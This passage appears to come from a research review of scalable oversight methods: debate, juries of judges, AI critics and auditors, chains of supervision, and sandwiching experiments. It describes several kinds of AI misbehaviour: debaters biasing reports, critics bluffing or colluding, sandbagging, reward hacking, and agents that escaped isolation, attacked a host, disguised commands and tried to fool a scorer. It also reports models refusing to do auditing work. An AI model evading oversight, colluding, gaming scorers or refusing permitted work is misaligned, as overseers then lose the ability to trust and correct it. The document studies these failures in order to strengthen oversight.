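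They work this out for a version of doubly-efficient debate in which one model reports a probability for each step of a calculation and the other may challenge a report. The judge rejects a challenged report only if it is wrong by more than a set tolerance, so a debater can nudge every report slightly in one direction and still win. The information these nudges convey grows with the square of their size and in proportion to the number of rounds, so a debate four times as long makes up for halving the nudges. As a partial remedy, they add a check for a consistent bias across many reports, but this gives the judge more work and blocks only this strategy.

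The mathematics measures how much information a transcript carries about a hidden fact, not what a person comes to believe, and the researchers ran no human experiment. But persuasion research raises the same concern about human audiences. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) includes the warning that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

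For training, the risk depends on the question. If a rater only has to judge whether a program is correct, and gets that right, the reward is right regardless of what else the debate suggested. The risk is greater when the same rater goes on to answer related questions, or when the verdict depends on an overall impression, as it would for a research plan. In the second case, an opponent can at least help by raising facts the other side left out, because those facts now affect who wins.

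### Juries

If one judge is easy to sway, a developer might ask several. This works well when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are independent. But if a persuasive argument makes each judge more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. In the invented example below, each judge is right 55% of the time, but rhetoric in favour of the wrong side lowers that by 8.6 points, to 46.4%.

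| Number of judges | Majority right, no rhetoric | Majority right, rhetoric for the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 46% |
| 3 | 57% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 40% |
| 101 | 84% | 23% |

Adding judges to a jury makes its verdict worse if the typical judge is more likely to be wrong than right. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that systematic errors of this kind could let a dishonest debater win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. Diversity matters because people who don't share a weakness are less likely to fall for the same argument.

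Carro and colleagues tested juries with both people and AI models. For human judges, a majority vote after the debate raised group accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest post-debate accuracy of any protocol with human judges. The researchers calculated both results by regrouping verdicts from other parts of the experiment and scoring each group as a single judge, so the 65.3% is not directly comparable with the 57.6% for people judging alone.

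Letting the judges talk to each other didn't improve their accuracy. In groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. Replacing the other people with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

Results from the AI panels may help explain why discussion can fail. In three-member panels of copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Forcing such panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Seven-member panels of different models with different personas improved during discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas, and the team didn't test voting in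 mixed panels. Adding more judges made no significant difference under any voting or discussion rule.

These results are encouraging for the simple rule of having people vote separately and giving confident votes more weight. But the debaters defended statements that the researchers had assigned to them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that the important test is the worst case across all the claims an adversary could choose to make. A policy in training effectively searches for such claims, and it earns the most undeserved reward from those that most of the jury misjudges in the same way.

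### Warnings and practice

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a language model that was trying to change their political views. Beforehand, they warned some participants that language models can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48% without significantly reducing people's general trust in AI. Telling people which way the model would argue made no detectable difference beyond the general warning.

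Labelling a text as AI-written seems to do much less. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports a study of 1,601 Americans in which policy arguments moved opinion by nearly ten points. The effect did not differ meaningfully between texts labelled as written by an AI system, texts labelled as written by a human expert and unlabelled texts, even though most readers believed the labels. Perhaps people need a reason to doubt the argument beyond knowing who wrote it.

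A warning may not halve a rater's mistakes. These participants were forming political opinions, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. A rater who discounts every argument by half also discounts the correct ones, which lowers $p$ along with $f$. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, raters deferred to the assistant despite repeated warnings that it could be wrong, though those warnings were about error, not an intention to persuade.

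Training evaluators to judge arguments better has the least evidence behind it. Liu and colleagues noticed that people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. A checklist that directs everyone to the physical evidence might therefore help. It is equally possible that careful readers are more likely to mention physical evidence, or that some stories had more of it. They propose asking judges to rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before deciding, but they haven't tested this.

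They take some of the idea from courtrooms, where they report that checklists and structured criteria have made different judges' decisions more consistent. For a jury, that consistency would also have a drawback. If every rater follows the same checklist, they will all miss any argument the checklist doesn't catch, so their mistakes become less independent.

In the detective experiment, every participant completed a practice round with immediate feedback before reading the main debate, but the rhetoric still influenced their verdicts. Professional raters could do hundreds of these rounds, including debates written to mislead them, but they would need new examples as the policy's style of argument changed.

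## Whether the assistant itself can be trusted

Raters can practise on misleading debates only if somebody knows which side is right. When none of a policy's trainers can evaluate its work, raters have to rely on an assistant, and an assistant able to detect such a policy's deception may be just as able to mislead the raters. If a second assistant checks the first, raters have to trust the second one instead. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes a similar chicken-and-egg problem in handing safety research over to AI.

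The regress affects only reports that the evaluator can't check. An evaluator can test a specific objection, such as the one about the /safedir check, without trusting the critic. But if the critic reports that it found nothing wrong in 40,000 lines of code, the evaluator has nothing to test. A policy whose work has a hidden flaw can earn undeserved reward only if the critic reports that it found nothing wrong.

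### A weaker assistant or an equal one

Developers could use a weaker assistant that they understand better, such as an older model with a long record of use. This assumes that noticing a flaw takes less ability than creating one, and that the older model is too limited, or too well tested, to deceive anyone. The warden experiment gives some support for this approach, since a weaker model helped people resist a stronger one. However, the stronger model had never been trained against the weaker one. Developers can learn about an assistant's ordinary mistakes from its long record, but a policy in training searches for unusual outputs that the assistant has never encountered. A weaker assistant may also fail to understand the work. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, critics that were no better than the judge at recognising right answers made no difference.

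An assistant as strong as the policy can follow more of the policy's work than a weaker one can, but developers have no better reason to trust it than to trust the policy. They have to rely on incentives, rewarding the assistant for exposing flaws. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because doing so lowers their reward. Rewarding a separate critic removes that conflict, but this approach assumes that real flaws bring the critic more reward than invented ones. That assumption failed when Google DeepMind's critic convinced a weak judge by bluffing. The approach also assumes that the critic can find the flaw, which obfuscated arguments can prevent.

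### A chain of assistants

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are meant to avoid large gaps in ability between supervisor and model by having each generation of models help supervise the next. There would be such a gap if a reviewer who can check a 50-line function unaided had to supervise a model that writes 20,000-line systems.

1. The reviewer grades many functions, and developers train model A on the grades.
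2. The reviewer splits a 1,000-line module into 20 functions. Copies of A report on each one, and the reviewer combines the reports into a verdict on the module. Developers train model B to give such verdicts directly.
3. The reviewer splits a whole system into 20 modules, B reports on each, and the reviewer combines those reports.

In iterated amplification, B only learns to reproduce the combined verdicts. In recursive reward modelling, the reports also help set the reward for a more capable agent, here the one that writes the systems. That agent can find designs that nobody in the chain would have thought of, and these may have flaws that nobody in the chain would notice. This risk is smaller when a model only imitates the combined verdicts.

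The reviewer never reads more than 20 reports at a time, so the method depends on how the work is split. If one module records times in local time and another expects universal time, both may pass review and the system will still fail. Someone has to think to ask how the modules fit together.

Errors can also build up. Suppose that A is wrong about 1% of functions, that its errors are random, and that one wrong report spoils the verdict on a module. Then 18% of module verdicts are wrong. If B learns these verdicts faithfully and one wrong module report spoils the verdict on a system, 98% of system verdicts are wrong. To keep the error rate for modules at 1%, the reviewer would have to correct about 95% of the wrong module verdicts before B learned from them.

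Disagreements between copies are likely to reveal random errors but won't reveal a habit that all the copies share. Transformer compares the risk to the telephone game, in which an instruction to check work carefully could gradually become an instruction to make the work look carefully checked.

### Shared blind spots

Shared errors are a problem even with a single assistant. Suppose an evaluator misses 30% of flaws and an assistant misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss $0.3 \times 0.2$, or 6%. If the evaluator also misses every flaw that the assistant misses, both miss 20%, and the assistant catches only a third of what the evaluator would have let through. In general, the share that both miss is

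$$e_1 e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two miss rates and $r$ is the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation between errors | Flaws that both miss, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 106 |
| 0.50 | 152 |
| 0.76 (the highest possible here) | 200 |

A more accurate assistant can therefore be the worse choice. If an assistant misses only 10% of flaws but the evaluator misses all of those too, 100 flaws go undetected, compared with 60 for the independent assistant that misses 20%. All these figures assume that the evaluator acts on every flaw the assistant reports, and the studies of over-reliance and under-reliance give reason to doubt that.

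*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured the correlation between errors in juries of AI judges. Each jury took the majority of several verdicts sampled from one model on the same item. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between answers, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for juries of MiniMax models. The majority of five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. Forecasts of jury accuracy that treated the votes as independent were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while those that allowed for the correlation were off by 0.8.

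Repeated samples of one model are an extreme case of shared errors, and a critic from another company should share fewer of the policy's errors. But Yang and colleagues found that juries of different models also did worse than they would if their errors were independent. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that people usually corrected more of Claude Sonnet's errors than Gemini did. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), found that different models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves.

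Common training data is a likely reason that different models make the same mistakes. Developers train their models on much the same websites, textbooks and public code, and sometimes on the outputs of one another's models. If thousands of web pages copy the same insecure way of checking a password, one model may write it and another may mistake it for good practice. Similar training afterwards can also give models the same habits of judgement. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, even the newest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts, and two judges that both favour the first answer will often be wrong together.

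### Shared error and collusion

An assistant may fail to report a flaw because it shares the policy's error and doesn't detect the flaw, or because it is colluding with the policy and stays silent or helps hide it. The evaluator sees the same clean report in both cases. An assistant with different training may catch a shared error. Preventing collusion requires rewards that penalize silence and barriers that keep the models from communicating.

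Debate's zero-sum reward is meant to supply that incentive. One reason for doubt is a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the others.

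Those agents shared an aim, because most had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the scorer. A critic that earns reward by defeating the policy has a different incentive, so the incident doesn't show that critics will collude. It does weaken the assumption that a model will always put its own score first, and it shows that developers can be wrong about whether their models can communicate.

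Planting known flaws, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT, measures how often an assistant fails to report flaws it should be able to find. The test is less reliable for detecting collusion, because an assistant that could tell planted flaws from natural ones could report only the planted ones.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on a chain of supervision. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. From the results they gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. The chance that the Guard wins is

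$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_H$ and $E_G$ are the ratings of the Houdini and the Guard. Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. The researchers then fitted lines showing how these ratings depend on general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena.

In the chain, a trusted model oversees one that is somewhat more capable, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. The last column below gives the estimate for a final model rated 400 points above the first overseer, with the best number of steps.

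| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden enemy among them | Both roles improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge two models arguing opposite answers | The Guard improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | The Houdini improves faster | 10.0% |
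| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | The Guard improves, the Houdini hardly does | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is close to no oversight, even though it is much higher than the other games' results, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, a Guard acting at random would almost never win. The estimates are lower for larger gaps, though Debate's can't fall much below 50%.

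In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis wrote more working backdoors, but a working backdoor from a strong model was no more likely to fool the Guard than one from a weak model. The researchers add that these backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people.

Whether extra steps help depends on how well a Guard does against a Houdini of equal general ability. Suppose the Guard has a 200-point advantage in that case, and so wins 76% of the time, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point in either role. Suppose also that the final model is 500 points more capable than the first overseer. With one step, the Guard is 300 points behind and has a 15% chance of winning. With two, each Guard is only 50 points behind, and the chance that both win is 18%. With three, each Guard is slightly ahead and wins 55% of the time, but the chance that all three win is only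 16%.

Engels and colleagues found conditions under which a chain raises the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%, but these require Guards with a very large advantage over equally capable opponents. With no advantage, one step is best and succeeds 5% of the time. With a 600-point advantage, the Guard beats an equally capable opponent 97% of the time, but the best chain succeeds only 79% of the time.

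The researchers estimated the results for these chains by extending fitted lines, without running the chains themselves. The estimates assume that each step is independent and that the lines do not level off. The researchers also prompted the models to misbehave instead of training them to, so a practised adversary may be able to do more than these games show.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a Chatbot Arena Elo rating may partly measure appeal to people instead of ability. Because those voters prefer validation, a model could gain rating points by becoming more agreeable, without becoming any harder to oversee. Two models with equal ratings might also differ greatly in their ability to audit code, which matters more than the overall rating to a developer choosing a code reviewer. The 400-point figures are best read as showing how steeply success can fall, not as forecasts for any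 real pair of models.

### Checking what AI analysts report

The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack relied on AI assistants that they couldn't fully check. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Semafor estimated that the transcripts alone were about as long as 10,000 novels. The team used about $400,000 of computing credits on AI analysts, and METR writes that it delegated heavily to "often-unreliable AI agents".

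The AI analysts tended to take the side of the agents they were studying. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes the investigators' finding that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the experiments under investigation. In one example reported by Semafor, an AI analyst failed to clearly describe an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious, and a second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The second opinion made the error worse, as one would expect from the calculation with correlated errors.

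The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. METR found that agents had worked out how to disguise their actions by running a different command from the one they appeared to run. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such disguises, all on a small scale. Even an honest assistant can still pass on falsehoods from the policy records it reads.

The investigators could catch some mistakes by changing the question or looking at more evidence. Their classifier was especially poor at telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories. They first took "PHASEONE" in the messages to be a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. But they warned that they had no protection against deliberately deceptive analysts. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly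 called the work a "slop-vestigation" and wrote that the analysts were about as capable as the agents in the incident.

Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. When the auditors were set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best caught nearly all cases of reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. If 100 out of 10,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, such an auditor would catch 80, miss 20 and flag 495 innocent ones. The researchers conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet for catching nearly every case. An estimate isn't enough for setting rewards, because a policy can learn from the cases the auditor misses.

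Two of the models the researchers tried, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do any auditing. The researchers suspected that a different prompt would have persuaded them, but an assistant that declines to examine misbehaviour also leaves a gap in oversight.

### An assistant built for oversight

In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce proposes training an assistant whose claims people can test. The assistant would answer questions about another model, called the subject model, by turning each question into a computer program.

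For example, the question might be when the subject model sandbags. The program takes a task description, such as "moderately difficult coding problems", and asks a language model to write 20 examples. The subject model attempts each example twice, once with a label marking it as a safety evaluation and once without. A judge model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. The assistant must find task descriptions for which the program reports such a drop. A person can then run the program and examine the replies.

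Training would have three stages. The assistant would first learn to predict the outputs of many such programs, which Transluce plans to generate partly from published research papers. It would then practise harder oversight tasks with rewards that a program can verify, and finally learn to translate ordinary questions into programs. Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be wrong, because running a program reveals its true output.

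That is true of the program's output, but the output may not answer the question. In the sandbagging example, one language model writes the tasks and another grades the replies, so a blind spot in either becomes part of the supposed ground truth. The subject model might also recognise an evaluation even without the label and underperform both times, which would remove the gap. If the assistant finds no examples of sandbagging, there may be none, or the assistant may have searched badly. The plan rests on the hypothesis that such programs can express any well-defined question about oversight. Transluce published the plan in July 2026 as a research vision, before training the full system.

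The proposal would still let evaluators reproduce problems the assistant reports instead of relying on the assistant's honesty. But they would face the original regress when the assistant reports no problem, or when nobody knows how to turn the question into a program.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on much more capable systems

In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to align superhuman AI, debated scalable oversight with Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal for debate and is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution. According to the transcript by gustaf (2026), *Transcript*, Yudkowsky began by saying that he expected aligning superhuman systems to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

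*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argued that playing AI systems off against one another stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. If so, rewarding a critic for exposing the policy may not prevent the two from colluding, and adding more critics wouldn't help. The argument concerns systems far more capable than any tested so far, so existing results can't settle it.

Irving's disagreement doesn't come from confidence in AI companies' plans. He told Reed, in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that these amount to some version of character training, scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. He thinks they might work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that they will. He says people can usually tell whether the work of models less capable than they are is good, but he expects that once models surpass human ability, they will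 increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors.

Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can notice in time when a link in the chain of oversight fails. A protocol might be designed to report uncertainty when a question differs too much from those on which people have proved reliable, so that developers would know when to stop relying on it. But a protocol that often declined to answer might lose out to methods that always answered, particularly if companies were racing each other.

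Christiano, who helped devise iterated amplification, takes a position between the two. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will work out a solution. People would then have to judge that solution, probably with AI assistance.

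## How to measure whether assistance works

To measure whether AI assistants improve people's verdicts, researchers need to know the right answers. Most experiments so far have therefore used material with an answer key, such as contest mathematics, detective stories and programs with planted bugs. But people need assistance most on questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether an AI-written plan for controlling superintelligence would work. How far the results extend to these harder questions depends heavily on the design of the test.

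### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way around this problem. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model using any technique they like, without help from experts or anything experts have written. The experts check the results only at the end. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model, except that someone can catch their mistakes.

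Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3. GPT-3's training data included more medical research than any doctor could read, along with a great deal of bad advice from social media. People with no medical training would try to get the model to give only the good advice. Doctors would grade the results, the researchers would improve the technique, and the process would repeat. The aim is a technique so dependable that non-experts get it right the first time, with no doctors to check.

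Researchers still use this design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user directs a model but lacks the time or expertise to check software. An expert then assesses how well the final document matches what the user wanted.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reported the first sandwiching experiment. It simplified Cotra's plan by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by replacing the experts with an answer key. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions up to professional level. The other used QuALITY with a five-minute limit, although its stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The assistant was an Anthropic chatbot with 52 billion parameters.

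| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, and their tactics were simple. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation and searched the story for it. On MMLU, they asked about each option separately, clearing the chat each time, to check whether the model's answers contradicted each other.

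The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions per condition. The researchers excluded the best unaided performer on each task because those two people beat the model on their own, so they didn't count as non-experts. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which removed one of the hardest parts of real oversight, knowing when a method is reliable enough to use. They also became overconfident. On MMLU, access to the model raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, and when the group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

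### Compared with what?

The size of a gain depends on the baseline. Suppose unaided people are right 50% of the time, the model alone 65%, assisted people 70% and experts 90%. The share of the gap to the experts that assistance closes is

$$\frac{\text{assisted} - \text{baseline}}{\text{experts} - \text{baseline}}$$

Assistance closes half the gap (20 of 40 points) when the baseline is unaided people, but a fifth (5 of 25 points) when the baseline is the model alone. The performance gap recovered in Google DeepMind's training experiment is the same kind of ratio. A developer who could accept the model's answers as they are should care about the fifth, because it measures only what people add to the model's own performance.

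In the 2022 experiment, assistance closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. With the model alone as the baseline instead of unaided people, those shares fall to 40% and 37%. That is still a substantial gain over the model, but people can beat a model without scrutinising anything it tells them.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, obtained the transcripts and looked for signs of scrutiny. On MMLU, people who reached the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached the wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that participants often answered on their own if they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise.

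People who know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest would score about 57%. If they instead deferred to a model that is right on 65.6% of the rest, they would score about 80%, which is more than the assisted participants scored. This estimate is generous because it assumes that people know exactly which questions they can answer, and that the model is as accurate on the questions they can't answer as on the others. Even so, deference could account for the whole MMLU gain.

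The transcripts don't prove that it did, because harder questions may take more messages. The pattern was also absent on timed QuALITY, where participants had never seen the stories and so couldn't have known the answers. The gain on that task therefore needs another explanation.

If deference does explain the MMLU result, the gain won't last. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes the human contribution as knowledge the models lack, which shrinks as models learn more. Once a model knows everything its evaluator knows, an evaluator who follows the rule "defer unless I know better" always defers, which provides no oversight and leaves accuracy the same as the model's own. In the crowdworker study by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfectly combining their answers could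 have raised accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone.

### Two attempts to beat simple deference

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers selected the questions so that the model was right 75% of the time.

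In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Beforehand, they answered 55% correctly. Those who only chatted with the model reached 69%, significantly below the 75% the model scored alone. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

The extended version adds that people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. It also examines 72 conversations in which people found the right answer despite the model's initial error. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the chat and argued for it. In 40 others, people caught the model in contradictions, pieced together useful information from its replies, or both. A competently deceptive model would avoid contradicting itself, so a technique that depends on contradictions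 may fail against the models for which it is most needed.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers had more time and better sources, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, knowing it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it.

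Twenty minutes of research made both groups more confident, on average, in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Participants' notes suggest this was due to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Many looked for something that contradicted the model, didn't find it, and took this as confirmation. They weren't wholly uncritical, since their confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right.

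Another ten people researched the same questions without an AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. This group was tiny and wasn't part of the random assignment, so its results are weak evidence, but they are a reason to include such a group in larger studies. Web research alone and the model alone were about equally accurate, and combining them produced no visible gain.

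The negative results apply to two simple forms of help and to models from 2023. They were partly due to poor advice. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Recchia and colleagues say that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods such as multi-turn debate.

They recommend that researchers compare any form of assistance with a baseline called open consultancy, in which people simply read the model's case for the answer it prefers. At the time, they knew of no published test in which assistance had beaten that baseline with human judges and a leading model. Elasky and colleagues have since made a similar comparison, but with AI judges.

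### What each measure misses

Even with a good baseline, average accuracy can hide a complete lack of oversight. In a hypothetical example, a policy gives 100 answers and 75 are right.

| Judge | Right answers accepted, of 75 | Wrong answers accepted, of 25 | Accuracy | False positive rate | $p-f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75 | 25 | 75% | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% | 0 |
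| Checks some of the work | 60 | 10 | 75% | 40% | 0.40 |

The judge who accepts everything is as accurate as the one who checks, but gives the policy no incentive to be right. A low false positive rate isn't enough either, because a judge can achieve it by rejecting everything. Splitting accuracy into $q_0$ and $q_1$ by whether the assistant was right, as in the over-reliance studies, would identify the judge who accepts everything, but it requires knowing which of the assistant's verdicts were wrong.

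Calibration, the match between a judge's confidence and how often the judge is right, can also be high when the judge catches no errors. A judge who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time could state 75% confidence each time and be perfectly calibrated. Something like this happened in Recchia's preliminary experiment. People who had not read arguments for both sides were worse at catching the model's errors, but their stated probabilities scored better because they trusted a model that was usually right.

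Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring how much a model gains by being honest. The same model argues for the right answer in one run and for the wrong answer in another. The researchers record the probability that the judge gives, in each run, to the answer the model defended, and compare the two:

$$\text{agent score difference} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

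If the judge believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations.

OpenTrust is an example of a worthless method in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would look excellent by average accuracy, even though its agent score difference is zero.

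The experiments used a variant that avoids infinite values and simplifies to $2(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}})$. This is twice the $p-f$ of the approval formula, with probabilities in place of acceptance rates. On 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. A judge working alone scored 1.24, and reading a single argument did not help, with a score of 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could question a lone consultant, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. The problems were easy and there was only one judge model, so the ranking is provisional. But debate's lead over an unaided judge is much smaller than its lead over consultancy, the usual baseline.

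This measure is an average, so it can hide questions on which the policy earns more by being wrong. If $p-f$ is 0.7 on 99% of questions and −0.5 on the other 1%, the average is still 0.69. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also reporting the worst cases, since a single piece of insecure code could cause a disaster.

### Why the test needs a model that misleads

A technique that catches a helpful model's accidental mistakes may fail against a model that is trying to get its mistakes accepted. Researchers often simulate such a model by telling an ordinary one to argue for a wrong answer. The result then depends on how well the ordinary model imitates a deceptive one.

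*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a stricter test. During training, the policy earns extra reward for outputs that a flawed overseer rates more highly than a flawless one would. If the policy still does good work, the oversight method is probably robust, at least on that task.

The task was a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The policy gives a one-word clue, and a program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping when it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words, out of six, that it guesses before then. The overseers were also programs, so the researchers could choose their flaws exactly. One overseer ignored two of the four bad words when it predicted the score. Another included all four but underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue. In some runs, the researchers trained a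 critic alongside the policy. The critic claimed that a particular bad word would be guessed before one of the policy's target words.

| Oversight | Overseer's flaw | True score, ordinary reward | True score, extra reward for misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Overseer alone | Skips bad words | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Overseer with critic | Skips bad words | 2.95 | 2.87 |
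| Overseer alone | Underestimates bad words | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Overseer with critic | Underestimates bad words | 2.60 | 2.40 |

With ordinary training, the critic seems barely useful, raising the true score by 0.17 when the overseer skips words. When the policy has an incentive to mislead, the critic raises the true score by 1.14. The unassisted overseer's score barely reflected the damage, falling only from 4.22 to 4.00 while the true score dropped by more than a third.

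The critic helps when the overseer skips a word, because it points out the missed word, but it can't correct an overseer who looks at the right word and misjudges it. In that case the true score under pressure was 2.40, about the same as the 2.38 reached without a critic when the policy only listed its target words.

The researchers argue that anyone claiming a result will carry over to real tasks should explain which human weakness the assistance makes up for. In their example, an assistant could read every clause of a draft law and predict the effects. This would help a reader who skims or lacks the knowledge to foresee them, but it would not correct for a reader's attachment to one provision, which leads them to judge its effects too kindly.

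The experiment used a word game and a small model, Llama 2 7B, with a few lines of code in place of each human. The method also requires a flawless overseer during training to determine when the policy has misled the flawed one. So, like every other test in this section, it can reveal weaknesses only on tasks where someone knows the truth.

### Stand-ins for superhuman models

To imitate the gap between people and a superhuman model, researchers have to put the judge at an artificial disadvantage. On QuALITY, for example, a five-minute limit leaves people unable to read the story, but they can still confirm a quotation in seconds. A technique that works by finding the right sentence might not help people judge a research plan, because there may be no single sentence that settles whether the plan is sound. The hidden passages in the early debate experiments have the same weakness. Pallavi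 Sudhir and colleagues gave some debaters a calculator that the judge didn't have, but the judge could still follow every step of school arithmetic.

Weaker AI judges really are less skilled than the models they judge, and they are cheap enough for training experiments. But they may share those models' blind spots, and they don't always respond to debate as people do. A developer can use them to rule out methods that fail even under these conditions, though success is harder to interpret.

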